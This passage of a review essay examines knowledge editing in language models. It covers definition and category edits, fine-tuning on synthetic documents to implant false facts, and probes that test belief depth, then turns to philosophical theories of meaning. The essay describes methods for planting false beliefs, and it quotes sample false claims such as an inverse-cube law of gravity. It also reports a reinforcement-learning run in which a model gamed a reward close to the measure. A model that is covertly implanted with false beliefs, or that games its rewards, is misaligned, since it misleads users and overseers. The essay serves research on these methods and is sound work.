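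After ROME edits, LLaMA-2-7B rejected 41% of the old instances but accepted only 19% of the new ones. If there was one question of each kind per concept, as the percentages suggest, the model rejected the old instance without accepting the new one for at least a fifth of the concepts. Its answers about unrelated concepts stayed the same 93% of the time, so it hadn't just started saying "no" to everything. Where it rejected both instances, the edit seems to have damaged the old use of the word without establishing the new one.

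One remedy is to edit some instances along with the definition. Niu and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B generate examples of the new concept and used MEMIT to install three or five of them as well. Both instance scores rose, especially in the inter setting, though answers about shared categories got slightly worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CONKE*, similarly found that adding more abstract and more specific versions of a commonsense edit made models' answers more plausible. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the formula, verbal description and worked examples of a rule such as Newton's second law as three forms that an edit should align. As with CaKE's practice questions, though, correct answers after such additions no longer show that the model worked them out itself.

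### Moving a thing into a new category

Another way to test the link between a category and its members is to move something into the category without changing its definition. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) does this with 976 edits across 41 categories of animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments. A typical edit is "A Siamese is a kind of dog". The edit doesn't mention barking, but the tester then asks what sound a Siamese makes, with "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo" as the options.

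Powell and colleagues distinguish properties that should change with the category, such as barking, from properties that cats and dogs share, such as having four legs. They call accuracy on the first kind "consistency" and accuracy on the second "invariance". They gave the same kind of multiple-choice questions to Llama-2 7B and to people.

| | Gave the new category | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
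|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| New category in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | – | 86% | 91% |

Random guessing would score roughly 25%. Fine-tuning again made the model repeat the new statement without changing its answers about related properties. For example, it called a Siamese a dog but didn't predict that a Siamese barks. ROME did better than chance but got fewer than half of the changed properties right. It was slightly more accurate on rare breeds and species than on familiar ones.

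The human score comes from 19 participants, who each answered 100 questions. They were told to imagine the change, and also that the thing inherits the properties of its new category. The model with the new category in its prompt was told to imagine the change but not that properties are inherited, and the models with edited weights were told neither. The fairest comparison is therefore between the participants and the prompted model, though the participants still had some extra help.

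That help matters because someone who learned that Siamese are dogs might reasonably conclude that some dogs meow. The instructions ruled out this conclusion for the participants, but nothing ruled it out for the edited models. TAXI could detect it with a question about whether any dogs meow.

Some of the errors may also reflect how models extend properties in general. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, found that unedited models are more likely to extend a new property from a category to a member when the two are very similar. By design, TAXI's edits put things into categories they don't resemble, such as cobras among dogs. An edited model could classify a cobra as a dog and still be less likely to infer that it barks, as it would be with unusual members of any category.

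### Reciting a definition and using it

Suppose a model behaves like most of the fine-tuned ones in ConceptEdit. It writes that a publisher is a very tall building, even when the question is reworded, but says yes when asked whether Victoria University Press is a publisher. If it also says that the Empire State Building is not a publisher, we have to decide what "publisher" means for this model.

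An actor could be in much the same position. Suppose Clara learns the line "A publisher is a very tall building" for an absurd play and says it whenever she hears her cue. She also writes novels, and she sends her manuscripts to publishing companies. She has learned to say a sentence, but her use of "publisher" everywhere else shows that the word still means the same thing to her.

But people can also misapply a definition they sincerely accept. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, discuss a contract that uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. David, an employee of the distributor, might be able to recite the definition and still report a similar name that isn't on the list. We would say he has made a mistake about the contract's term, since he would withdraw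 the report if someone showed him the list. Unlike Clara, David treats the definition as having authority over how he applies the word.

Clara and David would be hard to tell apart by their recitals or by a single wrong classification. They differ in which they revise when the two conflict, the recited definition or its application. A tester could check this by reminding an edited model of its own definition and asking again about Victoria University Press. Neither ConceptEdit nor RelEdit does quite this, but MICE comes close because it puts the definitions into the prompt before the question. LLaMA accepted old instances at a high rate under MICE, which suggests that the stated definition had little effect on how it used the word.

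A correct definition is normally good evidence that a person understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the likely misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, the same questions don't show that it understands.

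They tested this on seven unedited models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about examples wrong, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or alter an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. So models of that period already had a gap between reciting a definition and applying it before anyone edited them. The gap was much smaller, however, than the one fine-tuning left in ConceptEdit, where over 80% of definitions changed and almost no classifications did.

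How a model applies a word is therefore a better guide to what the word means for it than the definition it recites. The way it applies the word predicts more of its behavior, such as which names it will give an author looking for a publisher, whereas the recited definition mainly predicts how it will answer requests for a definition. Many people also use "chair" or "game" well without being able to define them. And a definition depends on how its own words are applied, so one that uses "building" and "tall" leaves open what counts as a building and what counts as tall.

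A single yes-or-no question about membership is still not enough to test how a model applies a word. Applying a word also includes naming members unprompted and drawing the inferences that go with the word, such as that a publisher can turn down a manuscript. A model can also apply a word inconsistently. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the newer o3-mini scored 0.03. If a model's answers conflict as often as GPT-4o's did, there may be no settled pattern of use to compare with its definition.

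There is some evidence that reporting something and using it can depend on different internal states in a model. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule: blue or green things go to Anna, and red or brown things go to Ben. Changing one part of the model's internal state always changed the colour it reported but never the person it chose. Changing another part always changed the person, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in a second model, Falcon3. The experiment tested colours mentioned in a prompt, not word meanings stored in weights, but it shows how an edit optimised to make a model output a sentence could leave unchanged whatever the model uses to classify things.

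Models can apply a definition given in the prompt much more reliably than the results for LLaMA suggest. Wu and Xiao gave models 1,244 questions that redefine a familiar word and require the new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 63.0%. Without the redefinition, the two GPT models used the usual meaning on about 98% of the questions. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary sentence completion. After the instruction that "letter" means "mouse", the probability of completing "The cat chased the tiny gray" with the word that fits the new usage rose from 0% to 59%, and the probability of the original completion fell from 18% to 2%.

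These models use the new meaning in sentences that don't ask for a definition, which the fine-tuned LLaMA failed to do. ConceptEdit and RelEdit tested weight edits only on models with up to about 7 billion weights, so their results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

A model may follow a new definition of a word and still show traces of the old meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" means "forest" and asked for a related word, comparing the probabilities of "forest" and "hospital". A control prompt gave the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". In all 11 model settings tested, the word from the new definition had a smaller average advantage over the word tied to the old meaning when the redefined word had strong associations, as "doctor" does. In one example, Gemma-2-2B still strongly preferred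 "forest", but by about half as much as in the control, measured on a logarithmic scale. The design borrows from the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of ink when the word spells another colour. People who have fully accepted a new definition can also still associate the word with its old meaning, so a leftover association doesn't show that a redefinition has failed.

A short definition may also not settle every case, and those in ConceptEdit average about 13 tokens. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a concept one model can convey to another with the best possible message. Most of the 1,270 concepts tested could be conveyed now or would be with larger models, but some would not be even then. Borderline errors after a definition edit are therefore weak evidence, whereas accepting Victoria University Press as a very tall building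 would be a clear error.

### Is an edited definition one more fact?

Someone who thinks that all knowledge edits change beliefs could reply that the model may have only stored one more fact about a word. ROME edits the triple (publisher, definition, very tall building) by the same procedure it uses for any other triple. Similarly, a person who misreads a dictionary can come to believe that it defines "publisher" as a very tall building. That is a false belief about the dictionary, and it needn't affect how the person uses the word.

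The sentence "The definition of publisher is very tall building" could also give a model the false belief that publishing companies themselves are very tall buildings. The two beliefs and a real change of meaning would each lead to different answers.

| What the edit changed | Is Victoria University Press a publisher? | Is the Empire State Building a publisher? | Is Victoria University Press a very tall building? |
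|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of "publisher" | No | Yes | No |
| A belief about publishers | Yes | Not settled | Yes |
| A belief about the word's definition | Yes | No | No |

ConceptEdit asks only the first kind of question and RelEdit only the first two, so neither can separate all three cases. In ConceptEdit, the fine-tuned LLaMA kept answering "yes" to the first kind, which fits either kind of belief and counts against a change of meaning. The reply looks right for these edits. It works less well for the concepts where LLaMA, after ROME, rejected the old instance and didn't accept the new one, because that result matches none of the rows. A model that had only gained a belief about a dictionary would have kept classifying publishers as before.

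The reply also doesn't rule out that editing a definition could change a meaning. Someone who uses "peruse" to mean "skim" may look it up, learn that it means "read carefully", and start using it that way. Their new belief about the word changes how they use it. GPT-6 Astra does something similar within a single prompt, where it is given a fact about a word and then uses the word accordingly. Most of the fine-tuned models in ConceptEdit could repeat the fact but didn't use the word accordingly.

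## Does training on documents produce something closer to belief?

Every weight edit described so far gives the model one statement, sometimes with a few paraphrases or practice questions. People rarely learn facts this way. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has probably read about it, seen it in films and heard about friends' trips there. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this kind of exposure. A language model writes thousands of news reports, textbook passages and other documents that treat a new fact as true, and the editor then trains the target model on them.

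Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked whether training on documents makes a model believe the implanted fact. They measured "belief depth", which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. A deeply believed fact should affect the model's answers wherever it is relevant, survive challenges, and have internal vectors that resemble those of other facts the model accepts.

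### Twenty-four claims and three methods

The main experiments used 24 claims, which Slocum and colleagues call "false facts" and sort by plausibility. The "knowledge cutoff" in the table is the date when the model's training text ends.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air |
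| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime crushed an uprising |

Each claim had a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and some consequences. This partly solves the problem of many possible worlds that Hase and colleagues raised. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the length of the year might change, or something might keep it the same, and a description can specify which.

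Slocum and colleagues then implanted each claim in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), and they kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited the weights so that the model would produce each one. For document training, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

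The web texts were included to stop the model from mentioning the claim everywhere. For the same reason, each synthetic document began with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. Without these two measures, trained models mentioned the claim in conversations that had little to do with it. For example, a model that had learned that a drug for ALS did very well in trials brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy.

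### How they tested belief depth

Slocum and colleagues ran three tests of whether the model used a claim that the question didn't mention. One false claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this claim, they had the model write code for a smart oven (a practical task), answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries (causal implications), and make a rough numerical estimate, or Fermi estimate, of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

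The challenges were more direct. One prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Another asked it to find the errors in a text that made the claim. In the debate test, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

The internal tests used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors to label statements true or false. The standard probe was trained on 200 statements about ordinary facts. The result counted in favour of belief if the probe labelled the implanted claim true and the original fact false.

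For the stricter adversarial probe, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could have detected anything the model had learned from synthetic documents instead of falsehood.

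### What each method achieved

Slocum and colleagues plot most of their scores without stating the numbers. The overall pattern was as follows.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Used most claims, except egregious ones | Mostly failed | Used most claims, except egregious ones |
| Implications and estimates | Used most claims | Mostly failed | Used most claims |
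| Told to distrust its training | Large drop | Failed | Small drop |
| Asked to criticise a text | Often rejected the claim | Failed | Accepted all but the least plausible claims |
| Debate | Often gave up the claim | Failed | Kept most claims, but fewer egregious ones |
| Standard probe | Read most claims as true | Did poorly | Read most claims as true |
| Adversarial probe | Mostly detected the falsehood | Mostly detected the falsehood | Missed every claim about events after the cutoff and 3 of 5 about events before it |

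The methods produced different results on the Kansas claim. Voters rejected the amendment, but when told to distrust its recent training, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both answered that it had failed, and the AlphaEdit model's answer contained no trace of the new story.

AlphaEdit often installed one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest. Slocum and colleagues attribute this partly to the form of the edits. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a longer sentence blurs the key to which the method attaches the new value. Generating more versions of each sentence didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit was built for triples, which put it at a disadvantage here, so these results show that it can't install a detailed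 story but are weaker evidence about its effect on a simple fact. For simple facts, the evidence against AlphaEdit is its low scores on reversed questions.

A prompted model used the claim in its reasoning and passed the standard probe, but often dropped the claim as soon as someone challenged it. These two tests may therefore not show belief, since a model can pass both while only going along with the claim.

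Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the unedited model rated each false claim in a multiple-choice question, and this prior plausibility accounted for about 60% of the variation in most later scores. The events after the cutoff are the weakest evidence of a changed belief, because Llama had no earlier belief about them to replace. Even before training on the documents, it rated many of the false versions more probable than the true ones, because the real events were surprising.

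In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had almost no effect on its acceptance of the claims. It switched positions partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but its final answer was still 450°F. Larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

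### Pretence and evidence

A model might also learn from the documents to role-play someone who believes the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that current measures can't distinguish this from belief. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play those.

In a related test, Slocum and colleagues told a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to pretend that a claim was true. It scored well on direct questions but used the claim much less in situations where acting on it would cause real harm. The model trained on documents kept using the subtle claims and those about events before the cutoff in these situations. Document training therefore doesn't produce the kind of pretence that an instruction produces. A model could still have learned a more persistent pretence, but as that pretence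 extends to more situations, its effect on what the model does differs less from that of belief.

Training can also teach a model to pretend to believe a claim. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt stated that the claim was false and instructed the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer accepted the claim.

Labelling the documents as false had much less effect. In another experiment, every document began with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious claims. When asked about such documents, the model easily identified them as untrustworthy, but training on them still changed its answers. Replacing invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones made no difference.

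A person who read 40,000 articles, each labeled false, would not normally come to believe them. If belief requires some sensitivity to the quality of evidence, the way models acquire these claims counts against calling them beliefs. But this objection may apply equally to what models learn in ordinary training, which also adjusts weights to predict text. Slocum and colleagues set out to measure how closely the claims resemble that ordinary knowledge, and the resemblance could be close even if the model acquired neither by weighing evidence.

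The trained models gave up the implanted claim much more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the false claim also made the unedited model much more likely to accept it, even though that model had learned the truth in ordinary training. These models normally defer to authoritative sources, so their deference here doesn't show that implanted claims are held less deeply than ordinarily learned ones.

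### The gravity case

Slocum and colleagues report that the model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational force between them to a quarter under the real inverse-square law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse-cube law.

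This is hard to explain as a change in what "gravity" means for the model. If training had given the word a new meaning that made the inverse-cube law true, the model should have accepted the text, which used the word as the training documents did. Instead, it treated the text as a mistake about the familiar force.

The result could be an ordinary lapse. A student who has memorised a wrong formula may use it in an exam but notice the error when checking someone else's work. But that student would normally then stop using the formula, and Slocum and colleagues don't report whether the model went back to the correct law in later problems. The result also fits fragmentation, in which one set of beliefs guides the calculations and another guides the criticism.

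Other tests also show that whether a model accepts an egregious claim depends on the task, and to some extent on who it is told made the claim. When a model had to choose between full descriptions of the true world and the false one, document training did not reliably make it choose the false one. In another test, the model first answered a question in line with the implanted claim and then had to criticise the answer. It was sometimes better at finding the error when told that a different model had written the answer.

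### Taught links or inference?

For plausible claims, training on documents produces results that look much more like belief than the results of weight edits do. But the model may have read about the claims' consequences during training, since the descriptions contained some of them and the 40,000 documents could have contained many more. Slocum and colleagues don't report checking how much the documents overlapped with the test questions.

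In one case published in detail, the description of the claim overlaps with the practical task used to test the model. The claim is that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence, a series of numbers in which each is the sum of the previous two. According to the description, high-frequency trading firms now build this effect into their algorithms. When asked to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm, the trained model proposed building in the effect. It did not have to infer that the claim was useful for such algorithms, because the description already included that use.

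Another question was whether finance students should take psychology courses. The description doesn't mention courses, so answering required at least a short inference from it. The trained model recommended the courses and cited invented details from the description: a researcher, a brain-scanning study and a hedge fund's results. The model edited with AlphaEdit suggested a mixture of psychology and traditional finance, without using the claim.

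Another problem appeared when the models were tested on the same claim by estimating how much tuition revenue certain universities earn from programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect and estimated $23 million. The AlphaEdit model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million. The model trained on documents mentioned it and estimated $66 million. The judge was told to check whether the response treated specific details of the false claim as fact, not whether the claim changed the number. The prompted model could therefore get credit for treating the claim as fact even though the claim made almost no difference to its estimate.

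These tests partly measure how readily the model recalls the claim. Ready recall is part of believing something, and weight edits often fail to produce it. But training on many documents about one subject also makes a model bring that subject up more than it should. The tag and the web texts greatly reduced this tendency without much effect on the belief scores, so the tendency can't account for the whole result.

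Some of the firmness the model seemed to show in debate could also have come from the documents. The description of the Kansas vote mentions high rural turnout and a campaign about "reasonable restrictions". When the opponent argued that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly, the trained model replied with these details. In the published exchange, the opponent mostly argued that the story was implausible and didn't give the real result.

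Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the description. Variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents make the model connect the claim with its other knowledge. But varied documents also state more of the claim's consequences, and a model that had only learned more consequences would show the same improvement, as Karmim and colleagues' small models did with two-hop facts.

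Other findings are harder to explain by overlap. The documents were all in English, but the trained models accepted the claims equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Qin and colleagues had found that weight edits rarely carried over between English and Chinese. So the new claims don't depend on particular English words, although this shows that the models can translate the claims more than that they draw inferences from them. Slocum and colleagues also mention that the false law of gravity affected the models' estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, a question that isn't directly about the law.

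*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a LessWrong post, examines whether models trained on a false claim also come to believe statements that the claim makes more likely but doesn't guarantee. The experiments used smaller Llama models and three false facts, with probes to measure belief in 20 such statements per fact. Belief in unrelated statements stayed largely stable compared with belief in the related ones. This is evidence against the idea that training makes a model accept every statement more readily, but it doesn't show whether the training documents already covered the related statements.

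The model may also infer the claim's implications as it writes. The responses to Slocum and colleagues' tests are long, so a model can state the claim and then reason from it, as Balesni and colleagues' models did with facts they had learned separately. If this happens, document training mainly makes the claim available when it is relevant, and the model works out the implications through its ordinary reasoning.

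A better test would use a consequence that no training document mentions. A comment on the LessWrong post about false beliefs gives a deliberately silly example: teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Documents about uranium are unlikely to discuss surfboards, so a "yes" would be good evidence of inference. An editor could also choose a consequence, remove every document that states it, and then test whether the model infers it.

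A model that was taught the links between a claim and its consequences could still believe the claim. Most people learned from books both that the Earth orbits the Sun and that this explains the year, and they still believe that the Earth orbits the Sun. But teaching the model these links undermines the argument that it must have a belief because it worked out the consequences.

### Facts with no documents of their own

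Testing a model on facts it has seen no documents about can remove the overlap. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, developed a form of document training that allows this, although their aim was to avoid training a new model for each fact. They generated about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and had a language model write documents about them. During training, each document followed a tag containing its fact. At test time, they put a new fact inside the tag and asked the trained model questions.

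Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. For simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Many of the questions require inference. For example, if New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas according to the tag, the model should name New York when asked for the highest national capital in North America, an answer no training document could have taught it. On implications and numerical estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on documents about each fact, except for events after the cutoff.

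But the new fact is in the prompt, so this is an in-context edit, and models can often reason from those without special training. The biggest change was in how the model presented the fact. Before training, when Qwen3-8B acted on the fact, its answers almost always cited the source. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

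People can cite a source for something they believe, as when they say "according to the timetable" about a train they fully expect to arrive. The belief rate can therefore understate belief, because a model fails the measure if it reports where it got its information. It can also overstate belief, because a model can stop mentioning the source without becoming more convinced.

The model trained with tags was again weak when challenged. On questions that took the real fact for granted, it did worse in every class than models trained on documents about the particular fact. In a separate test with 80 facts, a user twice told the model that it was wrong. The model trained with tags still held the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. In the other 53%, it either gave way or had never accepted the fact.

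Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. This raised the belief rate further on some tests, but they warn that it makes the results harder to trust, because the reward was almost the same as the measure. In one early run, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The warning doesn't apply to the rise to 0.86, which came before this stage.

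To get evidence that the reward hadn't shaped directly, they used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal vectors into words the model is likely to produce. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared among the top ten. Just after a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.534 such words per layer, compared with 0.007 after a true fact. The model trained with tags averaged 0.013 after false facts and 0.010 after true ones, so by this measure it treated the two alike.

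Another possible explanation is that the model became less inclined to react to falsehood in prompts generally. Training also reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34 on another set of statements. Before the reinforcement learning, a fact's score on this measure didn't predict whether the model would maintain it when challenged.

### Real and invented things

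Changing a belief about one thing should leave most other beliefs alone. Sutradhar and Roger checked for one kind of damage with a test from *Grafting*, by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026). The test asks whether a named thing is real or fictional and compares the probabilities of the two words:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)),

where e is the thing named. The test items included 24 well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts, and 24 names that the model had never seen, such as the mineral "orrenite" and the "Ondari River". Each had a real counterpart of the same type. Separation is the average p(e) for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

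| Qwen3-8B | p(e), invented things | Separation, invented things | Separation, famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.008 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Documents about one false fact | 0.343 | 0.620 | 0.925 |
| Documents about many facts, with tags | 0.116 | 0.842 | 0.985 |

The middle row averages the results of 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. These models put the chance that invented things were real at about one in three, up from less than one in a hundred. Their confidence in real things didn't fall, and their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

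One false fact does not imply that orrenite exists, so the documents may have taught the models something broader. Synthetic documents often contain invented experts and institutions, and the models may have learned from them that unfamiliar names in confident prose belong to real things. Slocum and colleagues' recipe includes an equal share of ordinary web text, so it might do less of this damage.

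Training on documents may change how readily a model accepts text in general, as well as how it treats the edited fact. The standard tests of locality would probably miss this broader change, because their questions cover real neighbours of the edited subject. Models use claims learned from documents more widely than claims inserted by weight edits, and keep to them more firmly when challenged. However, the two methods are harder to compare if document training also changes how the model treats other text.

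## What do theories of meaning say about an edited model?

Experiments can show which sentences an edited model accepts and what it infers from them. We also need a theory of what gives a word its meaning to say whether the model's words have changed their meanings. Block (1998), in *Holism*, sorts such theories by how many of a speaker's beliefs and inferences contribute to a word's meaning. Holists say all of them do, molecularists say only a few do, and atomists say none do. On other theories, a word's meaning depends on something outside the speaker, either the word's history or the inferences people ought to draw with it.

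Two edits make useful test cases. One changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, after which the model gives Rome as its city but France as its country. The other defines "publisher" as "very tall building", a definition that a model may learn to recite without applying it.

### Holism and changing one's mind

One motive for holism comes from how we test claims. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that evidence supports or undermines a claim only together with many background assumptions. If the meaning of a sentence depends on what would count for or against it, then no sentence has a meaning independent of other sentences. Another motive comes from how people learn theories. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, not one at a time from definitions.

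Holism seems to make it impossible to change one's mind. In Block's example, someone accepts the sentence "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" and later rejects it. What people accept affects what they infer, so the change alters the sentence's inferential role. If that role is its meaning, the sentence no longer means what it did when they accepted it, so they haven't changed their mind about any single claim. By the same argument, two people can never disagree, because a sentence that one accepts and the other rejects means something different to each of them.

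According to holism, the edit changes what "Eiffel Tower" means, but so would learning that someone had repainted the Tower. Holism even reverses the usual reading of the experiments, because a more successful edit changes the meaning more. A model that goes on to output that the Tower is in Italy has changed more of its inferences than one that still outputs "France". The definition edit also changes a meaning, even if the model only repeats the definition, because the model now accepts one more sentence containing "publisher". A strict holist therefore can't treat failed propagation as a sign that a concept has changed.

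Strict holism also raises a problem for propagation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), it implies that no one can validly draw a new conclusion, because accepting the conclusion changes the meanings of its words, which then no longer match the words in the premises. A model's inference from "The Tower is in Rome" to "The Tower is in Italy" would therefore be an equivocation. Few people would accept this about reasoning in general, and holists have looked for ways to avoid it.

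### How similar is the new meaning?

Block lists three responses. One, which he and Gilbert Harman have defended, replaces "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity. Block compares this to replacing belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Someone can be nearly sure of each of a hundred claims and still doubt that all of them are true, which looks contradictory only if we insist on a yes or no for each. On this view, if an edited model asserts that the Tower is in Rome, it is asserting something very close to what it denied before the edit.

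Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have a more basic objection. Two people can share the beliefs that cats are mammals and make good pets only if they mean the same by "mammal" and "pet", and a strict holist denies that they do. So a strict holist can't use those shared beliefs to explain why the two people mean similar things by "cat".

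Language models might help here, because they represent words as vectors, and we can measure how far apart vectors are. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates the idea with made-up counts of how often words appear near "paws", "bark" and "wing". The counts are (50, 77, 3) for "dog", (48, 4, 2) for "cat" and (0, 10, 47) for "bird". The cosine similarity is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". Modern models learn their vectors by predicting text instead of counting neighbours, but Grindrod and colleagues argue that they still rest on the same idea.

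They distinguish two ways in which meanings could be unstable. In absolute instability, words change position but the distances between them can stay the same, as when the whole vector space rotates. In differential instability, the relative distances change, and they argue that only this kind matters for communication. They built two small models from growing collections of text and found that a word's stability was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently it was used, so adding text didn't destabilize every word's meaning.

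Comparing distances between words partly answers Fodor and Lepore, because it doesn't require first deciding which beliefs two speakers share. It does require matching each word in one space with a word in the other, but that is easy when both spaces belong to the same model before and after an edit.

Even so, using distances to judge an edit has two problems. First, the answer depends on where we measure. ROME doesn't alter the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, so by that measure no meaning has changed, but in the layers after the edit, the vector at the end of "Eiffel Tower" may have moved a long way. Second, distances reflect facts about the world as well as meanings. "Eiffel Tower" is close to "Paris" partly because so many texts describe where the Tower is. If the edit moved it closer to "Colosseum", that could be a sign of a new belief or of a new concept.

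We could instead count how many of its old answers the model still gives. By this measure, a ROME edit changes a name's role much more than stating the new fact in the prompt does. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, ROME edits disrupted about four in five of a popular subject's other facts.

But low similarity in this sense doesn't show that the meaning is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has never been to Omaha and someone who grew up there. They share few beliefs about the city, but they can still disagree about it. Similarly, after a model has lost four in five of its facts about the Tower, its statements about the Tower may still refer to the same thing.

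### Splitting meaning in two, or giving up the distinction

Another response Block describes divides meaning into two factors. The internal factor is the word's role in inference, which can be as holistic as one likes. The other is the word's reference, the thing it stands for. Communication depends mainly on reference, while explanations of what people think and do depend mainly on the internal factor.

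The two-factor theory fits the Tower edit well. If "Eiffel Tower" still refers to the structure in Paris, the edited model's sentence is false, and a user who says "No, it's in Paris" contradicts it. The internal factor has changed, because the model infers different things from the name. We need to know the internal factor to predict the model's answers, and the reference to rely on them for information about the Tower. The theory also preserves the idea of similarity, since we can count two speakers as sharing a belief when their sentences are true in the same circumstances.

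But learning an ordinary fact may change the internal factor. Block describes twins who grow up in different communities, one where "grug" means beer and one where it means whisky. At ten, neither knows anything about grug that the other doesn't, so the internal factor is the same for both. By twelve, one has learned that grug is beer and the other that it is whisky, and Block and Hilary Putnam argue that the internal factor now differs. If they are right, a similar change after an edit is no evidence that something other than a belief has changed.

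Suppose the definition edit fully succeeded, and the model used "publisher" in all its inferences as a word for skyscrapers. The internal factor would fit skyscrapers, but the word might still refer to publishing companies, because people have always used it for them. Fodor and Lepore ask what makes the two factors correspond, and why a word couldn't have the internal role of "water" but refer to the number four. Without an answer, a two-factor theorist can report both facts about the model but can't say which one determines what "publisher" means.

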